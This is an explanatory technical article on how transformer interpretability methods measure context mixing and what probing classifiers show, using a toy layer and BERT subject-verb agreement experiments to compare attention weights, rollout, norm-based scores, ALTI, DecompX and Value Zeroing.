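# Context-mixing scores and probing classifiers as evidence about information in transformer layers

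## How a transformer layer mixes tokens, and what "encoded" and "used" mean

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with one vector of numbers for each token. A stack of layers updates these vectors. At each layer, a token's new vector can incorporate information from the other tokens, a process called context mixing. A token's vector after a given layer is its representation at that layer.

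A context-mixing score estimates how much each token contributes to another token's representation at a given layer. Researchers train a probing classifier, or probe, to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a representation alone. People often run both on the same model and want to treat one as evidence about the other.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) studied BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns by filling in masked words. When a fine-tuned version had to fill in a missing verb, a context-mixing score and a probe both jumped at layers 4 and 9. The score shows that layer 9 draws heavily on the subject noun when it builds the representation of the blank. This leaves open whether layer 9 encodes the noun's number, meaning whether it is singular or plural. Whether the probe confirms the score depends on what each measures,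 and neither measures whether the model uses the noun's number to pick the verb.

### One layer, step by step

A BERT layer consists of an attention mechanism and a feed-forward network. Token $i$ enters the layer as the vector $x_i$ and leaves it as $\tilde{x}_i$.

Attention runs in several heads side by side, 12 per layer in the standard BERT. Each head has its own learned matrices, and with them it computes three vectors from every token's input:

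$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the key as a label for the information at a token and the value as the content itself. The head compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of all tokens, and turns the results into attention weights:

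$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax function produces positive weights that sum to one over all tokens $j$. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, to get $z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A token with a large weight and a tiny value vector therefore adds very little to $z_i$.

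The layer then applies the output projection, usually described as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one matrix $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of $W_O$ and adding the products. The contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ through head $h$ is therefore $\alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h W_O^h$, and up to this step we can split the sum exactly by token.

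The residual connection then adds the token's own input $x_i$ to the attention output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned constants. The division depends on the whole vector, so the result cannot be cleanly split into contributions from each token. The feed-forward network then applies two linear maps to each token's vector, with a nonlinear function between them. A second residual connection and normalisation give $\tilde{x}_i$.

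Models differ in where they put the normalisation. BERT normalises the running total after each addition. GPT-2 normalises the input to attention and leaves the running total unnormalised, as written out in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025). In a model like GPT-2, a token's vector at any layer is its original embedding (the vector with which it entered the first layer) plus everything the layers have added since. In BERT, each normalisation rescales that total, so earlier contributions remain, but in altered proportions.

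Attention is the only one of these steps that moves information between token positions. Normalisation and the feed-forward network work on each position separately, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Sightline*, a study of which parts of a prompt reach a model's output. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions. *Sightline* also proves a bound for a single attention head. A small change at one position can affect the head's output at another through the value or the key, and both effects include the attention weight as a factor, so a small change does not get through that head when the weight is zero.

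The layer's other steps also affect mixing, because they can amplify or shrink what attention has brought in. Researchers disagree about how many of these steps a score should include, which is one reason several scores exist.

### A running sentence and a toy layer

The running example, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, is "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus". The model has to fill the blank with a verb. The grammatical choice is *were*, because the subject is *pictures*, but a model that relied on the nearest noun, *hat*, would choose *was*. The blank is the target token, whose representation is under study. *Pictures* is the cue word, because it determines the right answer, and *hat* is a distractor (linguists say "attractor").

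Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, so a toy layer with two-coordinate vectors is easier to calculate with. It has one head, an output projection that leaves vectors unchanged, and no normalisation or feed-forward network. The target enters the layer as (1, 0), and attention draws on three tokens: a separator like the one BERT puts at the end of a text, the cue, and the target itself.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
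|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| Cue (*pictures*) | 0.2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.40) |
| Target ([MASK]) | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.10, 0) |

The weighted values sum to (0.17, 0.40). The residual connection adds (1, 0), and the output is (1.17, 0.40).

### Mixed in

A layer mixes information from a token into the target if the value vectors that the token supplies through attention change the layer's output at the target, with everything else held fixed. In the toy layer, the cue meets this definition because removing its term would change the output from (1.17, 0.40) to (1.17, 0). Mixing is a matter of degree, and a claim about it applies to one layer and can apply to a single sentence.

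The "token" in this definition is a position in the sequence, and after a few layers a position holds information about more than its own word. By then, the representation at *of* may contain information about *pictures*, which the target can pick up from there. In BERT, information seems to travel mainly by this indirect route. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, had BERT choose verb forms while they cut attention links over ranges of layers. When they cut only the link from the masked verb to its subject noun, accuracy fell by about 10%. When they cut the links from all tokens to the noun, it fell by up to about 40%. A score that measures only the noun's direct contribution to the masked verb would miss most of the noun's influence.

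A layer can mix in a noun without encoding whether it is singular or plural. Suppose the toy layer's sentence becomes "The picture of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", the weights stay the same, and the head's value vector for *picture* is also (0, 2). The output is again (1.17, 0.40). The cue accounts for the whole second coordinate in both sentences, but the output is the same for singular and plural. If the value vector for *picture* were (0, −2), the output would be (1.17, −0.40), and the sign of the second coordinate would indicate the number. The cue's contribution has the same length with either value vector.

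We have good reason to expect something like this in real models. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. A head also works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can pass on only part of what a representation contains. One head might move information about the noun's topic or its position in the sentence, but not its grammatical number.

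### Encoded

Number is encoded in the target's representation at a given layer if, over some set of sentences, knowing that representation reduces uncertainty about whether the number is singular or plural. In the notation of information theory, this means $I(Z;R) > 0$, where $Z$ is the number and $R$ is the representation. A single sentence provides only one value of $Z$ and one of $R$, so it can't show whether number is encoded, although it is enough to compute a mixing score.

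Encoded information is decodable if a specified kind of probe, trained on specified data, can recover it. Probes test for encoding by measuring decodability. A common criterion, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) describe in *Conditional probing*, is whether the probe does better on the representation than on a baseline such as the word's embedding before any context is mixed in. That baseline is very low for a masked verb because the mask token is the same whatever verb it hides. Lasri and colleagues accordingly found no information about grammatical number in the mask token's embedding.

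The mask starts out with no information about the verb's number and can get it only through attention. If a probe can read number from the mask at layer 9, then that layer or an earlier one must have mixed it in. This assumes that the probe is not relying on an accident of the data, such as plural verbs tending to come later in the sentence. The probe's success does not show that layer 9 did the mixing, or that the information came directly from the noun.

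Even when a probe can recover grammatical number at a position, the model may not need it there. Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover nearly all of the number information at the masked verb by about the seventh layer. They then erased whatever such probes could find there, one layer at a time, and measured how well BERT still chose the verb. Erasing number at the masked verb made BERT worse only after the ninth layer. So around layer 7, number is encoded at the masked verb, but BERT can lose that copy and still get the verb right. Later layers probably supply the number again from elsewhere in the sentence. Consistent with this, erasing number at the noun's position still hurt performance at layers up to the eighth.

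### Used

A model uses the information about grammatical number in a representation, for a given task, if changing that information and nothing else changes the model's output. Testing this requires intervening on the network, and any claim of use must name the task, the layer and the position. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar philosophical proposal by Harding that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information to perform the task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes such claims less general. The restriction seems right here, since an experiment on verb agreement directly supports only a claim about verb agreement.

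Real interventions only approximate the ideal of changing the target property and nothing else, some more closely than others. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) located a few directions in BERT's vectors that separate singular from plural subjects, and flipped the vectors along those directions. If BERT then chooses correctly between *is* and *are* only about half the time, the intervention has erased number. If its accuracy falls to near zero, it is behaving as though the subject had the opposite number, which is much stronger evidence that it uses those directions. To check for side effects, they also flipped the vectors of words that have no number, and BERT predicted those words as well as before.

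A model can use information held at a layer even if that layer didn't mix it in. Applying the flip at the masked verb in layer 12 reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.6%, so the model was plainly using the number encoded there. Yet Lasri and colleagues conclude from their erasures that the masked verb stops acquiring number in the last three layers. The information had arrived earlier, and the residual connection carried it forward. The last layers may still mix in other information from the noun, since these experiments tracked only its number. In the toy layer, if the target enters as (1, 0.4) and the cue's attention weight is zero, nothing is mixed in from the cue. The 0.4 still reaches the output, and a later step that chose *were* for a positive second coordinate would depend on it.

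Mixing does not establish use either. Xu and colleagues looked at calls to language models in open-source programs, where the program inserts pieces of text into a prompt. Attention reads every piece at least a little, but 12–14% of the pieces left no visible trace in the output. (Their labels record whether the output reflects a piece. They are not the result of an intervention, so the figure is only indirect evidence about use as defined here.)

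*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials the model got wrong, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. The paper takes this to support the view that the information was "present but not used". *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample that makes this inference look weaker. In it, a model always outputs option zero, but its score for another option determines the correct answer exactly. A probe on the final representation is right on every error, and so is a decoder given only the model's scores for the options. The information therefore reached the scores, and the error arose in the last step, where the model picks the option with the highest score. The probe's success on errors shows that the answer was encoded, but finding out what the model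 did with it requires an intervention.

The definitions also appear to allow for a representation that the model uses but a probe cannot read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report something close to this in a vision transformer trained to count objects, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They replaced the middle-layer representation of an object in a one-object image with that of the same object in a two-object image. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although a linear probe could recover little about the count from such representations. In the final layers, probe accuracy was above 90%, but the swap had no effect.

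A model cannot use information where it is absent, so Lasri and colleagues treat extractability as a necessary condition for use. The middle-layer objects in Huang and Chang's model must have carried some information relevant to the count, either in a form that a linear probe does not pick up or only in part. Partial information seems plausible, because in images with more objects the swaps often moved the count in the right direction without restoring the correct total. A weak probe result is therefore evidence that the probe cannot decode the information, but much weaker evidence that the information is not encoded.

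## Scores computed from attention weights and vector norms

The simplest context-mixing score is the attention weight, which the model has to compute anyway. With $H$ heads in a layer, the usual score for the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is the average over heads:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^h$$

In the toy layer, raw attention gives 70% of the weight to the separator, 20% to the cue and 10% to the target itself. These numbers leave out the value vectors, the output projection, the residual connections, the normalisations and the feed-forward network. Later scores add these components one or two at a time, which changes the ranking of the tokens.

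### The dispute over raw attention

Much of the early argument about attention weights concerned an older kind of model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top that pools the word vectors for the prediction. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held consistently. The weights' mean rank correlation with a gradient measure (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word) was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost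 unchanged. For one negative review, the model's own weights were highest on *waste* and an alternative set was highest on *was*, but the output was 0.01 with both.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text and applied them to a frozen model, so they had not shown that a trained model could produce them. A set of weights can also explain a prediction without being the only set that would produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks barely need attention. On news articles, a model with all its attention weights fixed to be equal reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights.

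They then trained whole models, called adversaries, to make the same predictions as the original model while attending to different words. To test the new weights, they used them to weight the words in a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. On hospital records about anaemia, the adversary's weights did as well as the original ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training such adversaries failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Very different weights can therefore give the same predictions on some classification tasks, but this may not be true in general.

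The dispute is about what information a model uses to produce an output, rather than how it mixes information. There is still good reason to be cautious about treating attention weights as evidence of use. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that was told not to produce a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model's average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. The paper therefore treats attention weights as a "routing" signal and not as a direct indicator of information use.

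When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the film-review sentences rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7. This is probably because an LSTM's vector for a word already contains information about the neighbouring words, so a weight on that position is partly a weight on its neighbours. The same mixing affects attention weights in every transformer layer after the first.

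### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with this problem by tracing attention back to the input words. One of their methods, rollout, starts from each layer's matrix of head-averaged weights, $A^{(l)}$. It adds the residual connection to each matrix and then multiplies the matrices together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(l)} = \hat{A}^{(l)}\,\hat{A}^{(l-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

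The identity matrix $I$ represents each token's vector passing through unchanged. Entry $(i,j)$ of $R^{(l)}$ is the sum over all paths from input token $j$ to position $i$ at layer $l$, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Suppose that in layer 1, *of* attends to *pictures* with a weight of 0.6, *pictures* attends to itself with a weight of 1, and no other token attends to *pictures*. In layer 2, the masked verb attends to *of* with a weight of 0.5 and to *pictures* with a weight of 0.1. After rollout adds the residual connection, the path through *of* contributes 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and the direct path contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The total rollout score for *pictures* is therefore 0.125, most of which comes through *of*.

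Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then blanked out each input word in turn and measured the effect on the model's confidence in the right answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout, and 0.70 for their other method, which treats the attention weights as capacities and computes the maximum flow. Rollout's gain over raw attention was much smaller on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment. There they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

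Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, and it weights attention and the residual connection equally in every layer. For the toy layer, this gives the separator 35%, the cue 10% and the target 55%. But attention's output, (0.17, 0.40), is less than half as long as the vector (1, 0) that the residual connection adds. Rollout also describes a whole stack of layers, so measuring what one layer mixes in requires that layer's matrix from before the multiplication.

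### The length of the weighted value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, brought in the value vectors. They combined the value transformation and the output projection into one function, $f^h(x) = (xW_V^h + b_V^h)W_O^h$. The contribution of token $j$ is then a vector, and its score is the length, or norm, of that vector:

$$n_{ij} = \Big\| \sum_{h} \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j) \Big\|$$

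In the toy layer, the lengths are 0.07 for the separator, 0.40 for the cue and 0.10 for the target, or about 12%, 70% and 18% of their sum. The separator's weight is 3.5 times the cue's, but its value vector is a twentieth as long, so the separator contributes less than a fifth as much as the cue.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that separator tokens received very large attention weights but contributed little. Attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69 across separator tokens, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports an earlier suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. BERT also appears to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Vector length had a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank, with rarer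 words having longer vectors, while attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues tested raw weights and norms against human word alignments, using a German–English translation model. They paired each English word with the German word that had the highest score. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with norms. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. Norms seem to be the better guide to alignment, but they aren't informative in every layer. The case against raw weights is stronger for agreement in BERT, since *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that they pick out cue words less well than random numbers do.

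### Adding the residual connection and the first normalisation

The norm of the weighted value vector describes attention's output only. The layer then adds the target's own vector, which may be much longer, and normalises the total. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the score to both steps. The residual vector $x_i$ simply joins the target's own contribution. To split the normalisation by token as well, they kept the standard deviation at its actual value, which makes the rest of the operation linear:

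$$t_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - m(y_{ij})}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is token $j$'s part of the total $y_i$ before normalisation, $m$ is the mean of a vector's coordinates, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ contains a learned scaling constant for each coordinate. The new score is the length of $t_{ij}$. The vectors $t_{ij}$ add up exactly to the output of the attention block, apart from constant terms that belong to no token. But this decomposition describes only one input. Removing a token's part would also change $s(y_i)$, and therefore every other token's share.

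From the same vectors, Kobayashi and colleagues defined a mixing ratio, which compares what a token takes from its context with what it keeps of its own:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} t_{ij}\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} t_{ij}\big\| + \|t_{ii}\|}$$

In the toy layer, the separator and the cue together supply (0.07, 0.40), with a length of about 0.41. The target's own part is (0.10, 0) from attention plus (1, 0) from the residual connection, with a length of 1.10. The ratio is 0.41 / (0.41 + 1.10), or about 0.27.

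The table below shows how much the result depends on which steps a score includes. The BERT figures are averages that Kobayashi and colleagues computed on Wikipedia text.

| Steps in the score | Toy layer: separator / cue / target | Toy layer: mixing ratio | BERT: mean mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 70 / 20 / 10% | 90% | 97.1% |
| Attention weights, with half for the residual | 35 / 10 / 55% | 45% | 48.6% |
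| Weighted value vectors | 12 / 70 / 18% | 80% | 85.2% |
| Weighted value vectors and residual | 4 / 25 / 70% | 27% | 22.3% |
| The same, with the first normalisation | (none in the toy layer) | (none in the toy layer) | 18.8% |

According to the most complete of these measures, a BERT token's new vector comes mostly from its old one. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, which greatly overstates the mixing, because attention shrinks the vectors it passes on and the learned scaling in the normalisation reduces its share further. In the middle and later layers, the mixing ratio is 19–30% for masked tokens, compared with 15–20% for tokens overall. One might expect this difference, since masked tokens have to get their content from the context.

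Context can be important even when the ratio is low. The old vector may already contain much context from earlier layers, and a contribution with a small norm can still carry the one fact needed for the model's prediction.

### GlobEnc and the second normalisation

A BERT layer normalises a second time, after the feed-forward network. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, carried each token's part through this step too:

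$$t'_{ij} = \frac{t_{ij} - m(t_{ij})}{s(p_i)} \odot \gamma'$$

The vector $p_i$ is the total before the second normalisation, and $\gamma'$ holds the second set of scaling constants. The per-layer score is the length of $t'_{ij}$, and GlobEnc combines the layers by rollout. It does not use the equal-split assumption, because the score already includes the residual. The score leaves out the feed-forward network's output, except for its effect on the standard deviation $s(p_i)$.

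Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify sentiment and compared several scores, each combined across layers by rollout, with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance. The rank correlation was −0.11 for raw attention, 0.44 for norms and 0.73 for norms with the residual. It fell to −0.21 when the score also included the first normalisation, and rose to 0.77 when it included both normalisations.

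They attribute this to a few extreme scaling constants in each normalisation, where those in the second tend to counteract those in the first. A score that covers the layer only up to a point between the two normalisations includes a distortion that the layer later corrects. Extending a score to cover more of the layer can therefore make it worse, if it includes a new step but not the later one that offsets it. The gradient measure is also only an estimate of importance, but its faults would not easily explain a change from 0.73 to −0.21.

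### ALTI, direction and cancellation

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, questioned the use of length itself. The contributions $t_{ij}$ point in widely different directions, so a long one may have little to do with where the output ends up. A norm also squares every coordinate, which lets a few unusually large coordinates dominate. The score they proposed, ALTI, measures how close each contribution lies to the attention block's output $o_i$:

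$$d_{ij} = \|o_i - t_{ij}\|_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|o_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|o_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

The subscript 1 means that distances and lengths are sums of absolute coordinates. A contribution scores zero if its distance from the output exceeds the output's length. Like GlobEnc, ALTI can combine layers by matrix multiplication. It leaves out the feed-forward network and the second normalisation.

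ALTI did better than gradient methods in tests that delete the highest-scoring words and measure how far the model's confidence falls, though only slightly better on short sentences, including a set on subject–verb agreement. ALTI stops at the same point where the norm-based score went wrong in the GlobEnc experiment, yet it still does well. This suggests that squaring the extreme coordinates caused much of the problem, although the two papers used different tests.

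For the toy layer, ALTI gives the same shares as norms with the residual: about 4% for the separator, 25% for the cue and 70% for the target. The two agree because no contribution offsets another. Adding two words with contributions (0, 3) and (0, −3) leaves the output at (1.17, 0.40), since they cancel. Norms then give each new word about 40% and cut the cue's share to about 5%, while ALTI gives both new words zero and leaves the cue at 25%. The mixing ratio also stays at 0.27, because it uses the length of the summed context vectors.

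All three scores start from the same exact sum, and which one is right depends on the question. Both new words are mixed in by the definition of mixing, because removing either one alone would change the output drastically, and ALTI misses them. But the norms poorly describe the context's overall effect, since the output would stay the same if both words were removed.

ALTI scores depend on a contribution's direction only relative to the output. In the toy layer, ALTI therefore gives the cue the same score whether the contribution marks a singular or a plural subject, as a norm does.

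### Through the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network resists this kind of bookkeeping because of its nonlinear activation function $f$. In general, $f(a + b)$ is not $f(a) + f(b)$. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, replaced the function with a straight line from the origin through the point that the activation actually reaches. If the tokens send inputs $u_1, \dots, u_n$ to a hidden unit and these sum to $u$, token $k$'s part of the unit's output is

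$$\frac{f(u)}{u}\,u_k$$

These parts add up to $f(u)$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients, a method that averages the function's slope along the path from a zero input to the actual one. Because the activation depends only on the sum of its inputs, and $f(0) = 0$, the integral works out to the same expression:

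$$u_k \int_0^1 f'(\tau u)\,d\tau = u_k\,\frac{f(u) - f(0)}{u} = \frac{f(u)}{u}\,u_k$$

The two papers thus divide the activation in the same way but differ in what they do next. DecompX carries the contribution vectors themselves through the whole model and into the final classifier, whereas rollout requires reducing each contribution to a number at every layer. This gives each input word a signed score for each possible label, so the scores can show that a word counted against an answer. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX did better than GlobEnc, ALTI and gradient methods on standard tests of faithfulness to the model's predictions. For the contributions to add up, DecompX must also divide the model's learned constants among the tokens. It divides them according to how strongly each token's vector aligns with them, which is a convention, since the constants do not come from any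 token.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each step within a layer rearranges the map of contributions, using one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after the step. For the feed-forward network, the average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, with larger changes in BERT's layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The residual connection and normalisation around the network then partly undid its effect. A score that stops at the attention block may therefore rank tokens wrongly in BERT's upper layers, and one that stops right after the feed-forward network would overstate the network's influence.

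Even the fullest of these decompositions treats the attention weights as fixed, so none of the scores counts the effect a word has by drawing attention away from other words. The scores can also miss a word's effect on the activation. Suppose a hidden unit passes on positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, and the cue adds 1 to the total while *hat* adds −3. The total is −2, so the unit outputs zero and both words get a contribution of zero. Without *hat*, the output would have been 1. *Hat* has blocked the cue's contribution, but this can be detected only by removing *hat*'s input and running the rest of the layer again.

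## Scores computed by removing a token or taking gradients

We can see *hat*'s effect on the hidden unit only by removing the token's input and rerunning the rest of the layer. Value Zeroing, a score proposed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, works this way. Because the feed-forward network runs on the changed input, the method needs no rule for dividing the network's output among the tokens.

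*Explaining by Removing* (2020) reviews 26 explanation methods and describes any such method by three choices: how it removes something, which model behaviour it then measures, and how it summarises the effects. Value Zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero, measures the target's output from the same layer, and removes one token at a time. Each of these choices affects what the score can show.

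### The Value Zeroing procedure

For a target token $i$ in a given layer, the steps are:

1. Run the model normally, and keep the layer's inputs, its attention weights and the target's output $\tilde{x}_i$.
2. Choose a token $j$ and set its value vector to zero in every head. Leave all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, the normalisations and the feed-forward network. This gives an alternative output, $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
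4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{x}_i \cdot \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}}{\|\tilde{x}_i\|\,\|\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\|}$$

5. Repeat for every token $j$, and divide the scores by their sum.

Every layer starts from its unmodified inputs, so the score describes that layer alone. Rollout can combine the layers afterwards.

In the toy layer, the original output is (1.17, 0.40). Zeroing the cue's value vector changes the output to (1.17, 0), at a cosine distance of 0.0538 from the original. Zeroing the separator's value vector gives (1.10, 0.40), at a distance of 0.0002, and zeroing the target's own gives (1.07, 0.40), at a distance of 0.0004. The cue accounts for about 99% of the sum of the three distances.

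Value Zeroing gives the target token a share below 1%, although norms that include the residual connection gave it 70%. Value Zeroing removes only what the target supplies to itself through attention and does not change the residual connection. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* defends this choice against Kobayashi and colleagues' mixing ratio, which counts context already in the token's vector before the layer as the token's own content.

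That is a fair objection to the mixing ratio, but leaving out the residual hides how much a layer mixes. If all three value vectors in the toy layer were a tenth as long, the cue's distance would fall from 0.0538 to about 0.0008, but its share would still be above 99%. The normalised score shows only how a layer divides its mixing among the tokens, so the raw distances are needed too.

### Why the attention weights stay fixed

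*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues against the more obvious experiment of deleting the token from the layer's input, because the layer computes queries and keys from that input. Changing an input vector therefore changes the attention weights, and the results would describe a different attention pattern from the one the experiment was meant to explain.

The toy layer shows how large this effect can be. Deleting the separator makes the softmax redistribute its attention weight of 0.7 between the other two tokens. The cue's weight rises from 0.2 to about 0.67, and the output becomes (1.33, 1.33), at a cosine distance of 0.102 from the original. Deleting the cue instead gives a distance of only 0.054. Deletion therefore ranks the separator above the cue, although the separator contributed almost nothing to the original output.

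The deletion result still reflects how the layer works, because the separator's key was keeping the cue's attention weight down. Value Zeroing and norm-based scores exclude such effects by design. Excluding them fits the definition of mixing used here but would be a poor fit for the broader question of what would happen if the word were not in the sentence.

### The choice of distance

Cosine distance depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the old output and the new one. For small angles it is about $\theta^2/2$, so a token that turns the output half as far as another gets about a quarter of its score. Most of the cue's rise from 70% under the norm-based score to 99% comes from this squaring. With Euclidean distance, Value Zeroing gives the cue 70%, the separator 12% and the target 18%, the same shares as the norms of the weighted value vectors. The two methods must agree in the toy layer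 because it has no normalisation or feed-forward network, but they can differ in a real layer.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* repeated its measurements of cue alignment with Euclidean distance and with a distance based on rank correlation. The paper also tried normalising the representations first, because earlier work had found that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. The pattern across layers stayed the same each time. The paper suggests this is because Value Zeroing compares a token's vector with another version of itself, while the earlier problem arose in comparing different tokens. The check supports conclusions about which layers have high cue alignment more than it supports reading a share of 99% as literally 99% of the mixing.

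Cosine distance also misses any contribution parallel to the output. Suppose another token adds (1.17, 0.40) to the toy layer's output, doubling it to (2.34, 0.80). Removing this token would halve the output's length without changing its direction, so the token would score zero even though its contribution would have the largest norm of any from attention.

How much this matters depends on the architecture. BERT normalises the total right after attention, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change that only lengthens or shortens the vector. A token whose contribution is parallel to that total therefore leaves BERT's layer output unchanged, and any distance measure would give it a score of zero. In GPT-2, the running total keeps its length. Later layers change the direction of a longer vector less easily, so a parallel contribution can affect their results without changing the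 score.

### The choice of replacement value

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network, and researchers have debated at length what to put in its place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for a network's activations. They consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled, but they generally prefer values from a second, similar input, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to its training conditions.

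Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that replacing a value can do damage. The replacement deletes the information the original value carried, and it can also "spoof" later computation by inserting misleading information. They searched for the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least. Zero and the best constant both delete everything the original value carried about the particular input, so if replacing the value with zero does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing.

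They tested attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which uses the component's value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for the best constant.

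The problem these figures show probably doesn't carry over in full to Value Zeroing. Li and Janson replaced the output of whole components and measured the model's final prediction, so an unusual value could affect every later layer. Value Zeroing removes one token's contribution to an attention sum and measures the effect at the end of that layer. Zero also has a natural meaning in that sum, since a token with a zero value vector adds nothing. BERT often comes close to this without intervention when it gives separators large attention weights and short value vectors.

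Zero does have a specific problem, which follows from the arithmetic of attention. Write each value vector in a head as a common part plus a part particular to the token, $v_j = \mu + \delta_j$. The weights sum to one, so the head's result is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j = \mu + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The output includes the common part, $\mu$, in full whichever tokens receive the attention. Zeroing token $j$'s value vector removes $\alpha_{ij}\mu + \alpha_{ij}\delta_j$, while replacing it with $\mu$ removes only $\alpha_{ij}\delta_j$. Value Zeroing would therefore give a positive score to a token with a large weight and an exactly average value vector, even though any other average token would have supplied the same thing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses the same decomposition for attention-head outputs, and treats a large effect of zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the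 head under complete removal.

The mean has the opposite problem with separators. The average of the toy layer's three value vectors is about (0.37, 0.67), and using it in place of zero changes the ranking:

| Replacement and distance | Separator | Cue | Target's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, cosine distance | 0.3% | 98.9% | 0.7% |
| Zero, Euclidean distance | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| Mean of the three value vectors, cosine distance | 51% | 44% | 4% |

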